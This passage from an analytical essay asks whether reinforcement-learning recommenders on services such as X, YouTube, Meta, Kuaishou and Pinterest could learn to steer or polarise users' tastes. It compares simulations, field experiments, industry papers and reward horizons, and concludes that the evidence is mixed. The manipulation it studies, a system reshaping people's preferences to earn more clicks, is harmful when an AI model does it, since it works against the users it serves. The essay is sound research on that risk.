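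| Guess and colleagues | Facebook and Instagram users | Three months | Polarisation and political attitudes | None detected |
| Liu and colleagues | 8,883 in four experiments | About 23 minutes | Policy views, 0 to 1 | Mostly none, at most 0.05 |
| Piccardi and colleagues | 1,256 | One week | Warmth toward the other party, 0 to 100 | Up 2.1 or down 2.5 |
| Gauthier and colleagues | 4,965 | Seven weeks | Views on policy and current events | 0.12 standard deviations when switched on, none when switched off |

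The simulated users change far more in a day than the people in the experiments did in weeks, whether each recommendation is treated as a post or a video. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, eight opposing articles raise the strong left reader's click rate for her own side from 40 to about 61 per cent. Users in Carroll and colleagues' simulation can move 140 degrees around the circle of tastes in ten picks. Participants in the study by Piccardi and colleagues viewed an average of 158 posts in 44 minutes a day. At that pace, a full run of 30 recommendations would take about eight minutes, and seven weeks on X would include more than 7,000 posts. Thirty videos would take over two hours at the pace of Liu and colleagues' participants.

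A change in policy views or in warmth toward a party can't be converted directly into a change in click rates. These measures also don't always change together. One-sided recommendations on the imitation YouTube site changed which videos people chose but mostly didn't change their opinions. Hostile posts on X changed feelings without clearly changing engagement. X's algorithm changed views on current issues but had no detectable effect on party identification. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that party identification may take longer to shift.

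Taste in the simulators is closer to what someone would pick from a standard selection of items. A study could measure this by offering everyone the same selection after the experiment, as the imitation YouTube site roughly did with its balanced recommendations.

### When a slow change would still pay

Small effects don't necessarily remove the incentive to steer, because the break-even rate of change falls as the number of later recommendations grows. Suppose following the liberal account for a month, with its roughly 720 retweets, raised a Republican's click rate for conservative articles from 40 to 44 per cent. These rates are guesses, because Bail and colleagues did not measure clicks. Each retweet would then have multiplied the click rate by about 1.00013.

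That is far below the 1.026 needed for steering to be worthwhile over 30 recommendations, if this reader otherwise resembles the simulated strong partisan. But steering would be worthwhile in a run of more than about 5,700 recommendations, or 36 days at 158 posts a day. If the Republican noticed only one retweet in ten, each noticed retweet would have had a factor of about 1.0013, and steering would be worthwhile after about 570 recommendations, or less than four days.

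This can affect what a recommender learns only if its training gives enough weight to those later clicks. With a discount factor of 0.99, the break-even value stays above 1.007 however long the run is, so the recommender would have no incentive to steer at either rate. With the 0.999 that Kasirzadeh and Evans used, the break-even value falls to about 1.00075 in a very long run. The larger rate of 1.0013 would then be enough, but the smaller one would not.

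The change must also last. If a reader's hardening wore off by 1 per cent with every later recommendation, the incentive would fall as much as it would under a discount factor of 0.99. The experiments give mixed evidence on whether changes last. In the study by Piccardi and colleagues, hostile posts made people angrier and sadder while they were using the feed, but the survey afterwards found no significant effect on emotions. But the new accounts that people followed on X could keep affecting their feeds for months.

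Real people can also leave if they dislike what they see, which Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated readers cannot. In one of Liu and colleagues' experiments, moderates who started with a conservative video about guns spent 4.9 minutes less on the site when the recommendations were one-sided than when they were balanced. The average visit was 23 minutes. If each opposing article had a 3 per cent chance of driving the strong left reader away, and articles from her own side had none, the break-even value for 30 recommendations would rise from 1.026 to 1.058. That is above the simulator's average factor of 1.055, so the recommender would no longer have an incentive to polarise her.

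On these figures, a recommender could benefit from steering a Republican like those in the Twitter experiment over a long period. The Democrats' average change was too small to distinguish from zero, and polarising a user is never worthwhile for the recommender if opposing views leave that user unchanged or more moderate.

### People who are hard to move, or tests that were too weak

The small effects may mean that people's views are hard to change. Liu and colleagues designed their first three experiments to detect changes as small as 0.02 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, and mostly found none. They also cite a study of more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users in which nudges led people to watch more balanced news but did not detectably change their attitudes. Three months without the algorithm on Facebook and Instagram also had no measurable effect on attitudes. People hear about politics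 from friends, television and their own experience, so one feed may have little influence on views they have held for years.

But the studies may have been too short, or have looked at the wrong people and topics. Liu and colleagues say they can't rule out effects from months or years of recommendations, or on a small group of susceptible people. Most participants in the feed experiments had also used algorithmic feeds before, so some of the change may have happened before measurement began. And political opinions may be unusually stable, so someone with no view on chess or Korean cooking may be much easier to influence than someone with a view on gun control.

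These experiments also did not test a recommender trained to change people. Each applied a rule that its designers had chosen for some other purpose, and reported the average effect on a group. If opposing posts hardened the views of half of readers and softened those of the other half equally, an experiment that showed the posts to everyone would find no average change. A recommender that could tell the two groups apart could show the posts only to readers whose views they harden, and so have a larger effect than the experiment suggests.

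The evidence on political opinions is strong enough to reject, at least for most people, changes as fast as those in the simulations by Kasirzadeh and Evans and by Carroll and colleagues. We can infer much less from it about what a recommender could achieve over several years by choosing a different sequence of recommendations for each person.

Such a recommender would first have to learn which recommendations shift preferences, and this is harder when the effects are small. Suppose two groups of readers normally click 40 per cent of articles from their own side, and one group has just seen a single opposing article. If that article multiplies the click rate by 1.055, detecting the difference 80 per cent of the time would take about 8,000 readers per group, with one later click or refusal recorded for each reader. If the factor is 1.0013, it would take about 14 million per group. No experiment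 described here had anywhere near that many participants, but the largest platforms have enough users to run the comparison.

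## What is known of recommenders in use

Platforms do run tests on tens of millions of people. *Optimizing Long-term Value for Auction-Based Recommender Systems via On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Bhandari and colleagues, 2023) describes a six-week trial at Meta with 40 million people in each of two groups. One group got the company's existing ad recommender, and the other got a version that also counted later rewards. Engineers at several companies have published such work in enough detail for readers to judge whether a recommender could learn to steer users on a real service.

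### Rewards and horizons on live services

In *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2018) trained one of the programs that nominate videos for YouTube's pages before a separate model ranks them. Their method, REINFORCE, makes a recommendation more likely in proportion to the reward that follows it. Meta's recommender chooses ads and is rewarded for conversions, such as purchases or subscriptions. In *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*, Cai, Zuo and colleagues (2023) rewarded a recommender at the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou for how soon people reopened the app.

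| Service | Reward | Weight on later rewards | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | Clicks and watch time | Summed over 4 to 10 hours | Logs from several earlier recommenders |
| Meta | Conversions | About 0.8 per day, for 15 days | Logs from the existing recommender, refreshed daily |
| Kuaishou | Short gaps between visits, plus viewing and interactions | 0.95 per visit | Live sessions, with a delay |

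A simulated recommender can test any recommendation on its users, but YouTube's had to learn mostly from logs of what earlier recommenders had shown. Chen and colleagues correct for this by weighting each logged recommendation. If the new recommender would pick a video twice as often as the old ones did, that record counts double. An exact correction would also need a weight for every later recommendation, but multiplying so many weights makes the estimates very noisy, so they use only the weight for the recommendation itself. The new recommender is therefore trained on the viewing that followed each video under the old ones, which doesn't show whether different later recommendations would have led to more viewing.

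This makes steering in several steps harder to learn. For example, if half the articles that the old policies showed to the strong left reader from Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation were left-wing and the rest centrist, hardening her views would bring only half as many extra clicks in the logs. The break-even factor over 30 recommendations would rise from 1.026 to 1.052, close to the simulator's average of 1.055.

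YouTube's recommender learned only from videos that brought some reward. Chen and colleagues left the other videos out of its record of the user because they assumed that people hardly notice them. Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender polarises readers mostly by showing them articles they don't click, so YouTube's recommender could hardly have learned that strategy, even if it worked on real viewers.

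Meta's recommender has a similar limit, because it estimates the value of showing an item once and then following the existing policy. Repeated rounds of training can remove this limit, because once a modified policy goes live, its logs record what happens under it and the next round can use them. Xu and colleagues note that in small problems enough rounds lead to the best possible policy. They ran one round, and kept the estimate of long-run conversions below 8 per cent of each item's score.

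Kuaishou's recommender learns from live sessions how to weight eight predictions, such as how long someone will watch and whether they will comment. The app then shows the six videos with the highest weighted totals. The recommender could learn that favouring comments brings people back sooner, but it can't directly pick a topic for its effect on someone's tastes.

### What the live tests compared

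The version of Meta's recommender that counted later rewards raised conversions by 4 to 10 per cent. Unlike the myopic and long-horizon recommenders that Carroll and colleagues compared in simulation, Meta's two versions differ in more than whether they count later rewards. The existing one ranks each ad by the advertiser's bid multiplied by the chance of an immediate conversion. The new one adds a term for expected conversions that is not multiplied by the bid, which favours ads that people respond to over ads that pay well. Conversions might have risen even if the added term had counted only immediate ones.

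Xu and colleagues write that a good policy gains by moving users to "states with a higher propensity to convert", which is close to a description of steering. But a user's state in their model includes her past interactions with the recommender, so the move could be as harmless as showing her a tent before offering her a sleeping bag.

In every test at YouTube, both groups had the same reward function, so the tests did not measure the effect of the horizon. The largest gain, 0.85 per cent more viewing time, came from adapting the training to pages that show several videos at once.

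Cai and colleagues varied the horizon only in a simulator fitted to Kuaishou's logs. There, raising the discount factor between visits from 0 to 0.9 shortened the average gap between visits from 2.00 to 1.96 days. In the live test, they compared their full system with a method that searches for good ranking weights. After 100 days, people using the full system opened the app 0.45 per cent more often. The gain grew slowly for 80 days and then quickly. A gradual change in users could produce a delayed gain, but so could the recommender's training, which continued throughout the test.

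None of these tests offered both groups the same items afterwards, and neither did the experiment with hostile posts on X, so they cannot show whether anyone's tastes had changed.

### Newer systems that look one item ahead

Reinforcement learning has since spread to generative recommenders, which produce a code for an item much as a language model produces a sentence. Many of these systems use it without a long horizon, so the label "reinforcement learning" can mislead. *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), by Kuaishou's engineers, describes one that generates 512 candidate videos for a sampled user and learns from another model's prediction of how much the user would engage with each. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration of Reinforcement Learning in Generative Recommendation Models*, likewise take the reward for the next item from a teacher model that stays fixed during training.

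*OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes the successor to OneRec. By then OneRec served a quarter of Kuaishou's traffic, so engineers could train the successor partly on real viewers' responses to OneRec's own recommendations. The successor's reward is still calculated separately for each video. Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval* that live training like OneRec's makes a recommender agree with the ranking model but doesn't optimise long-term reward.

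The reward in the second version would weaken an incentive to steer users even over a longer horizon. It compares how long a user plays a video with how long she has played videos of similar length before. Suppose she used to play one-minute videos for 20 seconds and now plays them for 40. Once her history fills with 40-second views, another one earns no more than a 20-second view used to. The engineers wanted to correct for video length, but the comparison also removes much of the lasting gain from making a user easier to please.

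By contrast, Matveev and colleagues train their own system on logged music sessions with a discount factor of 0.9 and correct for several later recommendations instead of one, which removes part of the obstacle to learning a sequence. It can also simulate a listener's future responses and choose the track with the highest predicted return. So far they have evaluated it only on logged data and with the simulated listener, whose errors it could exploit.

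### Engineers who reward new interests

A recommender's designers may already believe that users whose preferences have changed are worth more, in which case the system doesn't have to learn it. *Advantage Amplification in Slowly Evolving Latent-State Environments* (2019) lists creating new interests among the main promises of reinforcement learning for recommenders. *Beyond Item Dissimilarities* (2024) reports a long-running YouTube test that took into account whether people wanted something new or familiar. The rationale was that introducing new interests is associated with a better long-term experience.

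Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) reason that people stay with Pinterest partly because they form new interests there. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, they describe a reward that doubled the training weight of items that people engaged with and that were unlike any of their established interests. In a live test, saves from the home feed rose by 0.42 per cent, and the share of weekly users with two or more kinds of interest rose by 0.18 per cent.

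If the reasoning is right, Pinterest deliberately steers users' tastes, showing some items because the change in taste will raise later engagement. But users may have had those interests all along and lacked anything to click on. Either way, the reward favours wider tastes, which is the opposite of what Russell fears.

Many companies now have long-term targets, but fewer pursue them with full reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues avoid it because it needs a lot of data and is hard to deploy. They instead use supervised training on what people do later in a session. At Netflix, *GenRec* (Li, Houthooft and colleagues, 2026) weights training examples by signals of long-term satisfaction. Sparr argued in 2022 that, given the trend toward long-term engagement, policies that exploit changing preferences "are bound to arise". That follows only if the changes are large enough to increase reward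 within the planning horizon and regular enough for the recommender to learn.

### A/B tests as selection

A company that trains only myopic models can still favor those that shift users' preferences when it chooses which model to keep. In an A/B test, it randomly assigns users to two versions of a recommender and keeps the version that performs better. Each user normally stays with one version throughout the test, so a version that happens to make its users easier to satisfy scores higher as a result. This effect appeared when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training to their simulated news service.

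A test can measure only the effects that appear while it runs. *Multi-Decoder OneRec* (2026) describes a seven-day test at Kwai, Kuaishou's service in Brazil, that measured usage time and whether people returned after one, three and seven days. Pinterest's tests on the home feed run for three to four weeks. Both periods are much longer than the few hours over which YouTube's recommender summed its rewards.

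Such tests can also detect small effects. If one version made one user in a hundred click 10 per cent more, average clicks would rise by 0.1 per cent. Pinterest reports gains of that size in its main measure of successful sessions as statistically significant.

A case at Pinterest shows that the length of a test can change which version of a recommender looks better. Wang and colleagues added a penalty for recommendations that people opened and abandoned within a second. The home feed's overall figures improved, but longer measurement found falling engagement and retention among less active users. The team then replaced the penalty with a rule that treated these users differently from more active ones. A shorter test would have missed the decline, though it may have had nothing to do with users' tastes.

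Selection of this kind probably pushes recommenders only weakly toward steering users' tastes. Krueger and colleagues compared 20 recommenders every ten steps, whereas engineers compare a few versions over weeks, and those versions differ mainly in how well they predict what people already want. Nobody has published a test of whether the winning versions succeed partly by changing users' tastes. A company could run one by moving both groups of users to the same recommender after the comparison. Like context swapping, reassigning users to versions every day would remove much of the credit a version gets for changing its users.

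### Whether slow changes would pay

*Advantage Amplification* also gives the main reason for doubt. It cites evidence from Google that some hidden traits of users change very slowly. This evidence includes a slow but persistent rise in engagement after YouTube diversified its recommendations. The long-term effect of a single recommendation is often tiny compared with the difference in immediate reward between items.

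The horizons that companies use can be compared with the earlier guesses for the Twitter experiment, which were that each opposing post multiplied a Republican's click rate by 1.00013 or 1.0013. The table applies each company's horizon to a reader who visits once a day, sees a feed of 158 posts, and otherwise clicks like the simulated strong partisan.

| Horizon | Number of posts it is worth at full weight | Factor at which steering breaks even |
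|---|---|---|
| YouTube, the rest of one visit | 158 | 1.0048 |
| Meta, 0.8 per day for 15 days | About 760 | 1.0010 |
| Kuaishou, 0.95 per visit | About 3,160 | 1.0002 |

At the larger rate of change, steering would be worthwhile over Meta's and Kuaishou's horizons but not over YouTube's. At the smaller rate, it would not be worthwhile over any of them. The comparison uses only the companies' horizons, since Meta's system places ads and Kuaishou's rewards return visits, and it assumes that hardened views do not soften again. Still, it suggests that the horizons companies use are close enough to the point where steering becomes worthwhile that the outcome depends on the true rate of change.

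A recommender would also have to detect the effect. At the larger rate, Meta's trial had nearly three times as many people as a simple comparison needs. But a recommender has to learn such effects for many kinds of content and user at once, from data that nobody arranged for the purpose. Cai and colleagues describe return visits as a noisy signal, because they vary with the news and the day of the week, and the reward arrives hours or days after the recommendation. Better matching of present tastes affects the next click, so a recommender will learn to do that first.

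### The dispute over Russell's claim

Russell wrote about algorithms that maximise click-through. If such an algorithm counts only the next click, training does not reward it for changing users' preferences, so Russell's argument has to rely on a longer horizon or on selection among versions of the algorithm. In 2021, zachfreitasgroff asked for evidence that the preference change Russell describes was already happening, specifically cases where algorithms alter what people want while their surroundings, including what they know, stay the same.

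One answer recommended a video by Jordan Harrod as an introduction to the evidence on YouTube. In the exchange that followed, under the title *Is The YouTube Algorithm Radicalizing You?*, one commenter objected that the video seemed to omit the interesting part of Russell's claim, whether the algorithm radicalises people "intentionally". Another doubted that current models have goals and thought intention was irrelevant. Training keeps whichever model scores best, and Russell claims that changing preferences is a good way to score well.

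The first commenter then dropped the word and asked what best explains why training selected a particular model. The commenter guessed that training would still select a model that shows extreme political content even if that content did not make people's views more predictable, because it also gets immediate clicks. This is an informal version of Kasirzadeh and Evans's comparison with a policy trained on fixed tastes.

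Another answer cited Facebook's experiments with deep Q-learning for notifications. That method can count later rewards, so the system would, at least in theory, have an incentive to change users' preferences. The experiments made the person who cited them more concerned, but that person could not tell whether a myopic method would have performed as well.

None of these answers supplied the evidence that zachfreitasgroff had asked for. Evidence for part of the claim has appeared since. In the randomised experiment on X, switching on the algorithm moved some people's political views. The experiment did not show that the algorithm promoted conservative posts because people with changed views would be more profitable, and the likes those posts attract today would explain their promotion equally well. Russell's account of the incentive may be correct, but no published study has shown that a deployed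 recommender shifts preferences because of it.

### Listening records and self-selection

Observational studies cover far more people than experiments do, but are worse at establishing causes. In 2020, Ashton Anderson, Lucas Maystre and colleagues studied how varied people's listening was on the music service Spotify. Listening that came from recommendations was associated with less variety. People whose listening became more varied over time also came to rely less on recommendations and more on their own searches.

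Recommendations may have narrowed what people heard, but people's reasons for listening can also affect both how varied their listening is and how much they use recommendations. Someone who wants familiar music while working may choose a recommended playlist for that reason. If a friend has just introduced her to jazz, she will search for albums by name, so her listening becomes more varied and she uses recommendations less, though the recommender caused neither change. Following the same person over time removes fixed differences between people, but her reasons for using the service can change from month to month.

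Even proof that recommendations narrowed listening would not show that the recommender was steering preferences, since a myopic recommender that serves present tastes can also narrow listening. The Spotify data also give little reason to expect a recommender to narrow listening as a strategy. People with more varied listening were more likely to stay and to pay for a subscription. If variety is part of the cause, a recommender with a long horizon would gain by broadening users' tastes.

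Such associations depend greatly on the method, as Pinterest's records show. Wang and colleagues looked for behaviour that precedes a lasting rise in activity. Lightly sampling many kinds of content seemed to be a good sign when they compared each person's activity with her own past totals, but a bad sign when they measured activity per item shown. They also found that people return sooner after longer sessions, but they call this result observational because keen users would both stay longer and come back sooner.

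### What an outside test would need

A convincing test would randomly assign people to one of two recommenders that differ only in whether training counts later rewards, and have them use it for months. Afterwards, the researchers would show everyone the same selection of items. To separate steering from early exploration, they would also need a third recommender, trained with an objective that gives no credit for changes in taste, such as the path-specific objective.

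Click records alone are not enough, because a researcher also needs to know what else the recommender could have shown and how likely it was to show each item. Even Chen and colleagues, working inside YouTube, could not log those probabilities, because several recommenders were running at once and many were outside the team's control. They had to estimate the probabilities with another model.

Since October 2025, the European Union's Digital Services Act has allowed approved researchers to request internal data from the largest platforms to study risks to society. Examples in the detailed rules include the content individuals have seen, the data used to personalise recommendations and the results of A/B tests. A platform can ask for changes to a request that would expose trade secrets.

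The field experiments on X, Facebook and Instagram described earlier all took place before this route opened. Access to public data has also been contested. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers who wanted such data. Records of past A/B tests could show whether differences between groups outlasted the test, if the platform kept measuring both groups after moving them to the same recommender. But the Act only gives researchers access to data. They still need the company's cooperation to retrain a platform's recommender or decide who sees which version.
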